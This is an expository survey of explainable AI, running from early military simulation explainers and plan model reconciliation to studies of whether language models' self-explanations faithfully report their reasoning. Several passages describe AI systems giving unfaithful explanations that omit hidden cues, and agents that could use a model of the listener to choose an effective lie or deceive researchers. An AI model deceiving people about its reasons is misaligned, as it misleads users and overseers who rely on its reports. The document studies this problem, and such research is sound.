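Early versions also answered questions about squads, the smaller units within a platoon. The developers removed these answers, partly to keep captains focused on platoons and partly because the answers revealed behaviour that did not match Army doctrine. Removing the answers may have helped captains, but anyone checking the software would have wanted them.

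Van Lent and colleagues called their feature "Explainable AI (XAI)" 12 years before DARPA's call for proposals, so the label is older than the DARPA programme to which Martens and colleagues trace it. Core, Lane and colleagues (2006), in *Building Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, credit them with coining "explainable artificial intelligence". Van Lent also co-wrote that paper, so it is not independent evidence that nobody used the term earlier.

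### What Langley and colleagues proposed

Langley and colleagues regard these two systems as the most relevant earlier work, but both controlled agents that reacted to events using knowledge people had supplied, and neither made its own plans. Langley and colleagues also credit both systems with answering questions about what would have happened in other circumstances. This is true of Debrief, but van Lent and colleagues state that their system did not perform "what if" simulations.

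The 2017 proposal concerns an agent that receives complex objectives, has relevant background knowledge and works for a long time with little or no human contact. It must record its decisions while it plans, acts and monitors its progress. Afterwards it must produce a summary in terms people understand and answer questions about specific choices. This requires four abilities:

- The agent can explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives it considered, what it expected from each and why it preferred one.
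- It can report what it did, in more or less detail as needed, and relate its actions to its goals, inferences and plans.
- It can explain how events departed from the plan and how it adapted. It can also suggest what would have been better in hindsight and discuss what it would have done in other situations.
- It can express all this in familiar terms, such as beliefs, goals and activities, even if it stores the information in another form.

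The commander's question about the abandoned goal mainly calls for the third ability.

An agent needs three things to have these abilities. First, its internal language must have terms for objects and activities that people recognize, for the choices it faced and for the criteria it used. Second, it needs an episodic memory, a record of its own experiences that includes the options it considered, why it preferred some of them, what happened when it acted and any surprises that made it change its plan. Third, it needs a way to interpret a question, retrieve the relevant part of this memory and report it clearly.

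Langley and colleagues knew of no system that had all four abilities. They suggested evaluating future systems partly by people's ratings of the answers and partly by whether people could predict the agent's behaviour in new situations after questioning it.

### The argument for building explanation in

Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, argue that developers should design explainability into a system from the start, as they do with safety, instead of adding it later. The case for making it an ability of the agent itself rests on three premises:

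1. If an agent does not record its reasons when it makes a choice, they may be lost.
2. A good answer requires the agent's goals and the options it rejected, which its behaviour does not reveal.
3. A listener may have further questions, and the agent can answer them.

Debrief shows that the first premise is not always true, since it recovered reasons that the pilot program had never recorded. Recording reasons at the time of the decision is still safer. Debrief could recover them only because it had stored the situation and could rerun the same program, whereas a robot that has kept learning since its mission might now decide differently. Johnson also acknowledges that Debrief could miss a reason that consisted of something being absent. And if either of two facts was enough for the decision, removing facts one at a time makes both seem irrelevant, because removing just one changes nothing.

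But, as the army game showed, an agent can record only the reasons its program contains. Core and colleagues point out that if simulated soldiers throw a grenade into a room before entering only because their program lists the steps in that order, the software cannot explain why they threw it.

Luckcuck and colleagues give the example of a rover inspecting a store of radioactive waste. On its way to waypoint B, it detects an obstacle, so it goes to waypoint C instead. An observer sees it arrive at C but cannot tell that it was heading for B or why it turned away. An explanation has to draw on the rover's goal, its sensor reading and its rule against collisions. In the architecture that Luckcuck and colleagues propose, all such information reaches a "central executive", which contains both the decision-making agent and a separate explainer.

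The premise is true, but it shows only that the explainer needs access to this information, not that the agent has to do the explaining. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) points out that one system can explain another, as when a smart-home app explains what a coffee machine did. Core and colleagues built a separate explainer so that they could connect it to several military simulations. But a separate explainer can become out of date when someone changes the agent, a problem Swartout designed XPLAIN to avoid.

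Some questions do require running the agent's own decision procedure. A nuclear inspector might ask the rover why it cannot go to a waypoint too close to a storage drum. If the rover has never tried to go there, its memory contains no answer. Luckcuck and colleagues would have the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, then report which rule forbids it. A separate explainer would need an exact copy of the agent to do this reliably. Luckcuck and colleagues had not yet implemented their design, so they offer no evidence of how well it works.

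Johnson's pilots support the third premise, since they kept asking about the explanations they received. But people can also question a separate tool repeatedly. For example, a refused borrower can test several changes to an application. Building explanation into a system also doesn't guarantee a conversation. Van Lent and colleagues limited captains to a fixed menu of questions so that the software could answer all of them.

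The three premises therefore support the more modest conclusion that developers have to give the agent explicit reasons, record its choices and keep its decision procedure available for questions. It then matters less whether the explainer is part of the agent. A tool added later to an agent with none of these may have only the agent's behaviour to work with.

### Why an agent's own account may not be enough

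Even an agent with a built-in explainer can give plausible reasons that played no part in its decision. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, rejects such rationalizations and requires genuine insight into why the agent acted. Langley argues that agents must therefore make decisions transparently, and that opaque rules of behaviour learned from large training sets "will not suffice". This requirement would exclude many learned agents. Experiments will have to determine whether language models can describe their own reasons faithfully.

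An agent whose reasoning is transparent can also give a dishonest report. To explain itself well, an agent may need a model of what its listener believes. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) shows that an agent can use the same model to lie, by working out which false statement would make its behaviour seem reasonable.

The record may also be incomplete. Luckcuck and colleagues leave the rover's main decisions to a logic-based program but allow neural networks for narrower tasks, such as recognizing objects. If a network mistakes a shadow for an obstacle, the rover's memory will contain the belief that there is an obstacle, but not why the network reached that conclusion. The rover would then faithfully explain a decision based on a mistake. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest showing the operator the camera image, which would make it possible to notice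 the mistake.

For these reasons, people outside the development team still need to check the agent. The army game shows that developers can decide which answers users see. One type of check uses mathematics to examine every way an agent's program could run. For example, it can prove that a rover will eventually believe it has reached its destination, but not that it will really be there, so someone also has to test the rover's sensors.

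### Correcting the listener's picture of the situation

A truthful account can still leave the commander puzzled if she and the robot have different information. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), working in Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University, addressed this problem in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. They use the term "soliloquy" for an explanation that considers only the agent's own model of the situation. In their alternative, model reconciliation, the agent looks for the smallest correction to the listener's model that would make its plan look like the best one.

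Suppose an earthquake has damaged a building and a robot has to reach someone trapped inside. The commander's map dates from before the earthquake, while the robot's map is up to date. The two maps give these travel times in minutes:

| Route | Commander's map | Robot's map |
|---|---|---|
| Main corridor | 4 | blocked |
| Side corridor | 6 | 12 |
| Loading bay | 9 | 9 |
| Back stairs | 11 | blocked |

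The robot goes through the loading bay. The commander thinks the main corridor would take less than half the time, so she asks for an explanation. The maps differ in three places, and the robot could report all three differences, but it looks for the shortest list of corrections that meets this condition:

cost of the robot's plan on the corrected map = lowest cost of any plan on the corrected map

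If the robot reports only that the main corridor is blocked, the commander will expect it to take the side corridor, which takes 6 minutes on her map. If it reports only the rubble in the side corridor, she will still prefer the main corridor. Once she knows about both, the loading bay is the fastest route on her map. The robot doesn't need to mention the back stairs, because she already thinks they are slower than the loading bay.

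Like the everyday explanations that Miller described, this answer compares the plan with the alternatives, leaves out what does not matter (the stairs) and depends on what the commander already knows.

Facts the robot leaves out can cause confusion later. Suppose that while explaining another plan, it mentions that a fallen wall has opened a shortcut to the back stairs. On the commander's map, that route now takes 8 minutes, so the loading bay no longer looks best to her, because she does not know that the stairs are blocked. Chakraborti and colleagues also define a longer kind of explanation that remains valid whatever other differences the listener learns about. Here, it would have included the blocked stairs from the start.

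The method also works when people misunderstand what a robot can do. A robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before moving, or it may fall over. To someone who does not know this, tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step. Telling them this one fact, that the robot must tuck in its arm before it moves, is enough to explain the plan.

A robot can sometimes avoid having to explain itself by doing what people expect, but this may require a higher-cost plan. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) measured this trade-off on simulated search-and-rescue maps in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up to an earlier study with the same main title. The robot's best plans had an average cost of 5.5 and required 2.5 corrections to the person's map. Compromise plans had a cost of 8.5 and required one correction. Plans that looked best to the person required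 no corrections but had a cost of 16.

The researchers also asked 22 people to play the robot and explain its plans by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Most of the 12 who had no limit on what they could include marked every difference. Most of the 10 who had to use as little information as possible gave the kind of minimal explanation the theory recommends. Many participants also added written comments, and some compared the costs of different routes.

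In a second experiment, 27 people saw the robot's plans and could give up a few game points to see corrections to their own maps. Those who asked for corrections usually judged correctly whether a plan was the best one or merely workable. But people also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already the best one on their own map. In theory they had no need to, but the theory assumes that people can find the best plan as well as a computer can, and a person looking at a map with many routes may not be sure. Telling the commander that the side corridor would take 12 minutes and the loading bay 9 would save her the calculation.

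There may also be several equally short explanations. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users value some more than others, so an agent cannot choose well by counting corrections. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021), the explanation depends on the listener's question. If the commander asks why the robot did not use the side corridor, the software adds a requirement to use it and plans again. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) questions whether an explanation has to show that a plan is the best one. Hybrid systems combine separate decisions with continuous changes, such as a draining battery, and no algorithm can find the best plan for every such system.

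A more serious problem is that the robot's model may be wrong. The original method moves the person's model towards the robot's, so the person would adopt the robot's mistake. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that allows corrections in both directions, used with a wheelchair-mounted robot arm that helps people with severe motor impairments. If the arm won't open a drawer because the software has recorded it as already open, the user can reply that the drawer is closed, and the software changes its record.

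Besch and colleagues also drop the assumption that the robot knows everything the person believes. A language model looks for conflicts between the user's question and the robot's lists of known objects, objects in view and possible actions. Users can correct facts about the current scene, but teaching the robot a new skill often requires an expert. Some corrections take effect without further checks, so a mistaken user could introduce an error.

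### Contrastive answers from agents with beliefs and goals

Luckcuck's rover is a belief-desire-intention agent. Its beliefs are its information about the world, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. People explain their own actions by what they believed and wanted, so the records of such an agent are fairly easy to turn into explanations.

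These explanations can become long. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, gives the example of an agent that can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, either the agent's own or a borrowed one. The agent picks up its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full answer to "why did you get your own card?" has six parts:

- It wanted coffee from the kitchen.
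- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann, the colleague with the coffee machine, was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred coffee from the kitchen to coffee from the shop.

If the user asks why the agent got its own card instead of a colleague's, Winikoff's method removes everything the two options have in common. Both lead to kitchen coffee, so the explanation leaves out Ann and the shop. The remaining explanation is that the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

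To measure how much shorter contrastive explanations generally are than full ones, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees of goals and actions and compared the two kinds of explanation for each action. Once full explanations had more than ten parts, the typical length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same, however long the full ones became.

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people, analysing answers from 104 participants after excluding careless or inconsistent responses. Participants read about three decisions by a robot making pancakes and three by a search-and-rescue drone. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions for all six decisions.

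Participants preferred the contrastive version for two decisions and the full version for two others, and had no significant preference for the last two. For example, they liked the contrastive explanation that the robot had mixed the ingredients by hand because it had no mixer. They disliked the explanation that it had flipped a pancake with a spatula because it had a spatula. That explanation answered why the robot had not tossed the pancake in the air, which Winikoff suspects few people were wondering, and omitted that the first side was ready.

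The same problem may explain the other case in which people preferred the full version. A drone had agreed to guide a rescue worker, but its battery was low and it flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it was flying there instead of charging because it had not yet reached the station. A reader probably wanted to know why it had stopped guiding the rescue worker, much like the commander whose robot abandoned a goal. Only the full version included the reason, which was the low battery. Winikoff recommends letting users name the alternative they have in mind.

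Participants who saw contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than those who saw full ones. Their median ratings on a five-point scale were 3.5 versus 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone. But neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than none. For the spatula and the charging station, people given full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people given none. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce confidence.

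Both systems were trustworthy, so more trust was a good result here. The study did not test whether contrastive explanations also make people trust a system that has made a mistake. For the commander, it would be more useful to know whether these explanations help people notice that a robot abandoned the wrong goal.

### Explaining a choice and justifying it

The commander may understand why the robot abandoned its goal and still think it should not have done so. Langley (2019) distinguishes explainable agency from normative agency, which an agent has if it follows the norms of its society as far as possible. These norms include laws, orders, customs and moral principles. An agent that follows them and explains its activities in terms of them has what Langley calls justified agency.

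Langley illustrates the difference between explaining and justifying a decision with someone who drives a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital, speeding and running red lights but taking care not to hit anyone. The driver can explain this by saying it was the fastest way to the hospital, but to justify it, has to add that saving a life matters more than obeying traffic laws. Similarly, a robot could explain that it stopped surveying a building because it had found an injured person, and justify this by saying that its orders rank rescuing people above surveying.

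Langley asks more of a justification than Górski, who would accept one that does not describe a judge's actual thinking. Langley requires the agent to have considered the norm when it made its choice and to have stored that norm in memory with its other reasons.

Langley hypothesizes that an agent that can explain its choices and take norms into account needs no additional machinery to justify itself. If developers can represent norms in the same way as goals, the software that explains choices by goals should also be able to explain them by norms. Langley suggests testing this by adding each ability to an agent separately, then combining them and checking whether the agent's justifications are acceptable. The simplest norms, such as a ban on entering a certain area, resemble ordinary limits on a plan. Conflicting norms are harder to represent, as are circumstances that make breaking a norm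 more acceptable. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) pursues a related aim by having planning agents that follow explicit policies summarize the logical reasons for an action.

This kind of justification gives the commander more to dispute than an explanation that cites only the robot's goals. She can argue that the robot misapplied its orders, for example, because the person it stopped to help was not injured. If it applied them correctly and she still disagrees with the result, the people who wrote the orders need to change them.

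## Language models that explain themselves

A planning robot can explain why it abandoned a goal only if its developers gave it explicit goals and recorded its choices. A language model, a neural network trained to predict how a text continues, can answer "why?" without either. If a loan officer asks one why it recommended refusing an applicant, it writes a reason within seconds. It can restate that reason in plain words for the applicant or in legal terms for a regulator, and answer follow-up questions. Researchers call this a self-explanation, a model's own account in words of why it gave an output.

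A language model can't explain an answer by printing the rule it used, as MYCIN did, because it has no such rule. It produces the explanation the same way it produced the answer, by repeatedly calculating which words are likely to come next. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that this process has no access to information about how the model reached its answer. According to the paper, the explanation still sounds convincing because developers train models to be coherent and helpful, and because models tend to agree with the people they talk to.

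A language model can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. Herrewijnen and colleagues review studies in which people found self-explanations persuasive even when the answer was incorrect. In their example of a medical diagnosis, a layperson may accept an explanation full of technical terms, while a doctor may notice that the reasoning is flawed. Langley ruled out agents with opaque learned behaviour because he wanted genuine insight into their reasons, so the question for language models is whether their fluent explanations are also faithful to how they reached their answers.

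### Hints that the explanation leaves out

In an influential 2023 study, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a language model's explanation of its answer can leave out what led the model to that answer. In this kind of test, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues describe it in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), researchers put a hidden cue in the prompt that pushes the model towards a particular answer, then check whether its explanation mentions the cue. If the cue changed the answer but the explanation gives only respectable reasons, the explanation is unfaithful.

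Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, made a similar measurement on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model. They added a line such as "Hint: A" to multiple-choice questions, chosen so that removing the hint would change the model's answer about half the time. They then asked the model whether removing the hint would change its answer. It predicted a change only 8.6 percent of the time. When the answer stayed the same, the model predicted it correctly in 96.4 percent of cases, but when the answer changed, it predicted the new one in only 10.3 percent.

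Mayne and colleagues point out that such cues mislead stronger models less often. A test that depends on misleading the model therefore leaves few cases to examine, even if the model's other explanations are no more faithful than before.

Another common way to test an explanation is to delete the words it cites and check whether the answer changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that this works for language models. Removing a comma can change an answer, and the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. A model may also still classify a review as favourable after researchers remove every favourable word. That could mean that the explanation was false, or that the model relied on general knowledge once the text made no sense.

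### Predicting a model from its explanation

Mayne and colleagues avoid both hidden cues and damaged text. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. Suppose a model judges that one patient has heart disease but that another, who differs only in age, does not. If its explanation of the first answer mentions the influence of age, an observer is more likely to predict the second correctly.

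The researchers tested 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets. The subjects included heart disease, diabetes, income and moral dilemmas, and every question had two possible answers. Outside the moral dilemmas, the cases in a pair came from real records and differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers. Each saw the first case and the model's answer to it, and predicted the answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

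gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70 percent of the time without explanations and 79 percent with them, the gain is 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30 percent. A gain of 100 percent would mean the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative gain would mean they made the observers' predictions less accurate overall.

All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11.0 to 36.5 percent. The observers' accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The explanations were therefore informative, but even with the best ones, observers still made nearly two thirds of their original mistakes. Randomness in the models' answers explains only part of the remaining mistakes. For one model with a gain of 35.6 percent, the researchers estimated that an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would have achieved a gain of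 77.8 percent.

Jacovi and Goldberg warned that an explanation can improve people's predictions without describing the model's reasoning. Any sensible account of why a patient might have heart disease could remind an observer which symptoms matter. To test for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. If a model has privileged access, an advantage over outside observers in describing its own workings, its own explanation should be more useful than the substitute. The table gives the average gain for the three strongest models in each family:

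| Model family | Gain with its own explanations | Gain with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, observers gained more from a model's own explanations than from substitutes written by a different model that saw only the question and the answer. This is evidence of privileged access. But the substitutes provided about nine tenths of the gain, so a positive gain is weak evidence that a model has examined itself. The self-explanations may still be true, since models trained on similar text may weigh symptoms in similar ways.

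Some explanations also failed badly, which the average does not show. Depending on the model, between 5.8 and 15.1 percent of explanations from the ten models listed were highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted the wrong answer after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight ahead and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and gave a reasonable-sounding principle, that it would not actively intervene when the numbers were equal. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, it violated that principle and chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

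Explanations were least informative on the moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6.0 percent, compared with 42.8 percent on diabetes. The researchers did not find that models were generally hiding social bias. In the income task, for example, changes to a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes to race, sex or age did not. They suggest that models mostly have trouble putting their use of relevant facts into words. But none of the tasks gave a model an obvious reason to misreport, so the results provide little evidence about models that have one.

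### Training a model to describe its own workings

Developers train language models to write text that people find helpful, and rarely reward them for describing their own calculations accurately. Li and colleagues present interpretability as a capability that developers can train into a model, as well as something outside researchers do to it. To train a model this way, they needed questions about its workings whose answers they could establish independently, and they used three kinds.

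One kind concerns what an internal pattern represents. As a language model reads, it converts each word into a long list of numbers, and certain patterns in these lists tend to appear with certain kinds of text. A pattern that appears with "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might represent city names. The researchers took descriptions of such patterns from Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, and trained the model to produce the matching description when they fed a pattern into it.

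Another kind concerns which of a model's internal parts affect its answer. The researchers had a model complete the sentence "Paris is the capital of", then ran it again with some internal numbers copied from its run on "Rome is the capital of". If the answer changed from France to Italy, those numbers had influenced it. The model being trained had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

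The remaining kind concerns the influence of the prompt. The researchers ran the multiple-choice questions with and without hints to measure the effect of removing each hint, then trained models to predict that effect.

In each case, they trained a copy of the model to explain the original and trained other models to do the same job. For Qwen3-8B, these were the percentages of explanations that were right in full, covering both whether the answer would change and what the new answer would be:

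| Explainer | Effect of changing internal numbers | Effect of removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Training made most of the difference, and the copy of Qwen also learned to explain Qwen much better than Llama did.

The results for internal patterns complicate the idea of self-knowledge. A copy of Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 out of 100 for describing the original's patterns, compared with 70.3 for Qwen3-8B and at best 74.1 for a Llama model almost nine times as large. But Llama-3-8B, a close relative of the original, scored 77.0. The researchers found that explainers did better the more their internal numbers resembled those of the model they described. The copy's advantage seems to come from this similarity, which a closely related model can share.

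Self-explanation also needed far less data. With 0.8 percent of the available training examples, the copy of Llama reached 71 to 89 percent of its final performance, depending on the measure, and Qwen reached 24 to 66 percent. Needing less data is useful because it takes a lot of computing to establish what each pattern represents.

Trained explainers still depend on the outside methods that supply their training labels, and can learn those methods' mistakes. The catalogue's labels were noisy enough that the trained explainers' descriptions scored slightly better on one measure. Li and colleagues accept that these explanations are a quick view into a model, and that users "must always" validate them against more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high. They warn that better self-description could lead people to trust a model too much, or help a misaligned model deceive them.

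### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Training a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves. If the training examples describe the model as it was before training, it might learn to accurately describe that earlier version instead of the current one.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that this need not happen. They recorded how Qwen3-8B answered questions with and without a cue, then trained it on explanations written from those records. During training they also penalized the model for departing from its original answers, but some answers changed anyway. They then checked which explanation the model gave when its old and new behaviour called for different ones.

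Suppose the original model answered A with a hint and B without it, but the trained model answers B both times. According to the training examples, removing the hint would change the answer, but for the trained model it changes nothing. In such cases, the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79 percent of the time. The figure was 82 percent for a task about flattery, in which the model judged people's conduct in stories written in the first or third person. It was 63 percent for a task about whether a user's stated role affected the model's refusal of a request.

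The researchers call this introspective coupling. It disappeared when they removed the penalty and let the model's behaviour drift further. In another experiment, they deliberately made some training explanations wrong. The effect appeared when at least 70 percent of the explanations agreed with the model's current behaviour and collapsed at 60 percent. That is not a general threshold, because the effect survived when all the explanations came from a Llama model whose correct explanations matched Qwen's on only 53 percent of questions. Accuracy still fell from 88 to 69 percent.

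In a further test, the researchers gave the model new behaviour to explain by teaching it answers to nonsense questions, without explanations, while it learned to explain its answers to ordinary ones. It then predicted how hints would affect its answers to those nonsense questions with 90.5 percent accuracy, and to new ones with 79.8 percent. Changes to the model's internal numbers that altered its answers also tended to alter its explanations, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the answers and explanations come partly from the same calculation, which would be a good reason to think an explanation is faithful.

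Each model learned to explain one kind of cue, though, and chose from a narrow set of possible explanations. Results from an experiment with different learning rates did not fit the researchers' account of when coupling occurs. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the study by Li and colleagues, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence for privileged access.

### Noticing an influence and disclosing it

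A model that can answer a direct question about a hint may still not mention the hint when a user asks for its reasons. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) separates these two abilities. In one example, Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. A model asked for the motive might answer that Jordan wanted to be helpful. If the researchers add that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model might answer instead that Jordan wanted to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer has to mention the secrecy.

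The researchers scored models by the correlation, across cases, between whether the inserted word changed the answer and whether the model identified it as an influence. A perfect score was 1, and a model that always or never identified the word would score zero. One method trained the models to reply yes or no when asked whether the inserted word had changed their answer. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from about zero to 0.54 and Qwen3-8B's from 0.11 to 0.55. But when asked to explain their answers in their own words, the same models often gave generic explanations that didn't mention the inserted word.

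The other method used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The models were rewarded for mentioning the insertion if it had changed the answer and for leaving it out if it had not. After this training, Llama's explanations scored 0.54 and Qwen's scored 0.40. When the insertion was someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", the scores were 0.66 and 0.61.

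This disclosure did not carry over well from one kind of influence to another. Llama models trained on inserted words scored only 0.18 on inserted opinions, and Qwen models showed no such transfer. A developer who trains a model to disclose the influence of a teacher's opinion cannot assume that it will also disclose the influence of an applicant's name. The explanations also became shorter, which reduced false mentions but could leave out context readers need.

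Like Guo and colleagues, the researchers relied on records of the model's behaviour from before training. They did not measure how far its answers had changed since. Part of the improvement could therefore have come from the model's behaviour moving towards those records.

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, found better transfer between different forms of explanation. They blanked out each word of a sentence such as "I hate waking up early" in turn to find the one that most influenced the model's answer, then trained the model to name that word. This also made the model better at rewriting sentences to reverse its own answer, and training on rewriting helped it name influential words. Training it on correct answers to the original task did not have the same benefit.

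The scores remained modest after training. In the larger of the two models, removing the word the model named reversed its answer in 25.5 percent of cases, up from 14.0 percent before training. Some of the remaining explanations may also have been faithful, because this test, like Debrief, misses a reason when either of two reasons was enough to produce the answer.

### The evidence against privileged access

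*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, reports several negative results alongside these successes. In one, Song and colleagues asked models to predict their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. The models predicted their own setting no better than they predicted other models' settings. Apparent introspection may therefore sometimes be general reasoning about how language models behave.

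Temperature is a demanding test because software normally applies the setting after the network has calculated its probabilities, so there may be little inside the network for a model to report. The result is still a useful warning, since a user who asks about the setting may get a confident answer whether or not the model can detect it.

Two other studies in the survey cast doubt on the methods used to demonstrate access to a model's internal workings. In one, AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave in altered situations, and tools that read the model's internal numbers helped them no more than transcripts of its conversations did. In the other, a program could pass standard tests of describing a model's internal states without seeing those states, so a high score does not prove that an explainer has access to them.

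Researchers have inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a model and found that the model sometimes reports it, even without special training. Barez and colleagues conclude that privileged access to a model's own internal states is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

The size of the advantage also varies. In Mayne's experiments, which used models without special training, the gain from a model's own explanations was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points larger than the gain from another model's. In Li's experiment, the advantage was 25 points after training on one type of hint. A bank that uses an ordinary language model should expect an advantage closer to the one in Mayne's experiments. Even the 25-point advantage would apply only to the kinds of influence that developers had trained the model to report.

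### A model that teaches its user

Users can ask a model about whatever remains unclear in its self-explanation, which they cannot do with a chart of attributions. This advantage holds even if the model has no privileged access to its own workings. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) builds on it by proposing "agentic interpretability", in which a model proactively helps a person understand it better over several turns of conversation. The model tracks what the person knows, wants and misunderstands, and uses this to decide what to explain next.

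Miller found that people adapt explanations to what the listener knows, and a language model can do the same. This extends model reconciliation, in which a robot starts with a copy of the commander's map. A language model has no such copy of its user's beliefs and has to infer them from the conversation. If a user mentions that she has never heard of a technical term, the model can use that information many turns later without asking again.

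Kim and colleagues are especially interested in knowledge that models have and people lack. In earlier research, chess grandmasters learned new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any person. Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that could talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, choose a concept just beyond the player's ability, name it, and set puzzles that lead up to it. They take the idea of teaching slightly beyond a learner's current level from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky.

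These are proposals, not experimental results, and they would be hard to test. Users' replies help determine the explanation, so people receive different ones, and researchers cannot easily repeat a conversation under identical conditions. Kim and colleagues suggest measuring practical results, such as whether developers find faults in a model faster. They also suggest having the model write a summary at the end so that others can examine what it told the user.

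They concede that the approach depends on a cooperative model. A conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is trying to mislead the person. For high-stakes safety work, such as checking a model for deception or hidden goals, they think inspecting its internal workings may be more suitable. A model could also use its picture of the user to choose an effective lie, as Sreedharan and colleagues showed for planning agents.

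One of their suggestions combines the two approaches: researchers would question a model while altering its internal workings, much as surgeons talk to patients during some brain operations. A deceptive model would have to keep its explanations consistent with changes it did not choose, which might expose contradictions. This could help researchers in a laboratory, but someone refused a loan has no access to the model's internal numbers.

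### Systems of many steps and tools

Many language models now work as parts of larger systems, in which they plan, look things up, use other software and pass results to one another. Suppose a bank uses one model to read payslips, another to retrieve credit records, a third to assess the application and a fourth to write to the applicant. The first model misreads an income of 45,000 as 15,000. The third recommends refusal because the income is too low, and gives that as its reason. The fourth repeats the reason in a polite letter. Both explanations accurately describe the step they cover, but neither shows that the refusal resulted from a misread payslip.

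*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes how errors spread from one step to later ones. A mistake may do no visible harm at first, then limit the reasoning two steps later, lead to a poor choice of software two steps after that, and cause a failure only at the eighth step. An explanation of the eighth step would then describe the failure without its cause. Outdated information in a system's memory or a message that one model misinterprets can have the same effect.

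Collecting an explanation from every part does not solve this. One part may produce a map of important pixels, another a list of influential words, and a third a log of its actions. Investigators have no common scale for comparing these, so they cannot easily tell whether a misread image or a badly chosen tool contributed more to the failure.

Shapley values do not help much either. They require an estimate of how the system would perform without each part, but a system that cannot read the application usually cannot do anything else with it. Dividing credit for the result between the part that reads the application and the part that assesses it makes little sense when each needs the other.

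Zhu and colleagues want developers to build tools that trace causes through a whole run, and to test them on systems with planted faults. In the bank's case, this would mean keeping the payslip, the figure the first model extracted and every later use of that figure. An investigator could then correct the figure, rerun the remaining steps and see whether the refusal stands. Zhu and colleagues do not test such a tool, and it would be harder to build for a system that handles many customers at once or whose models give different answers on different runs. Still, the bank could keep these records even before models can describe themselves perfectly.

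### When a self-explanation needs an outside check

Some uses of a self-explanation don't require knowing what happened inside the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments that people can evaluate. For example, a model might set out the clinical evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to a doctor. She can look up the test results it cites, check whether its conclusions follow, and reject any that don't. This works only for readers who can judge the argument. Others could easily accept a bad one, as the persuasive explanations of wrong answers show.

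Faithfulness matters more when someone uses the explanation as evidence of how the model reached its output. If the explanation is unfaithful, a borrower contesting a loan refusal disputes the wrong item and a developer repairs the wrong part. Herrewijnen and colleagues themselves insist that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, however useful it seems.

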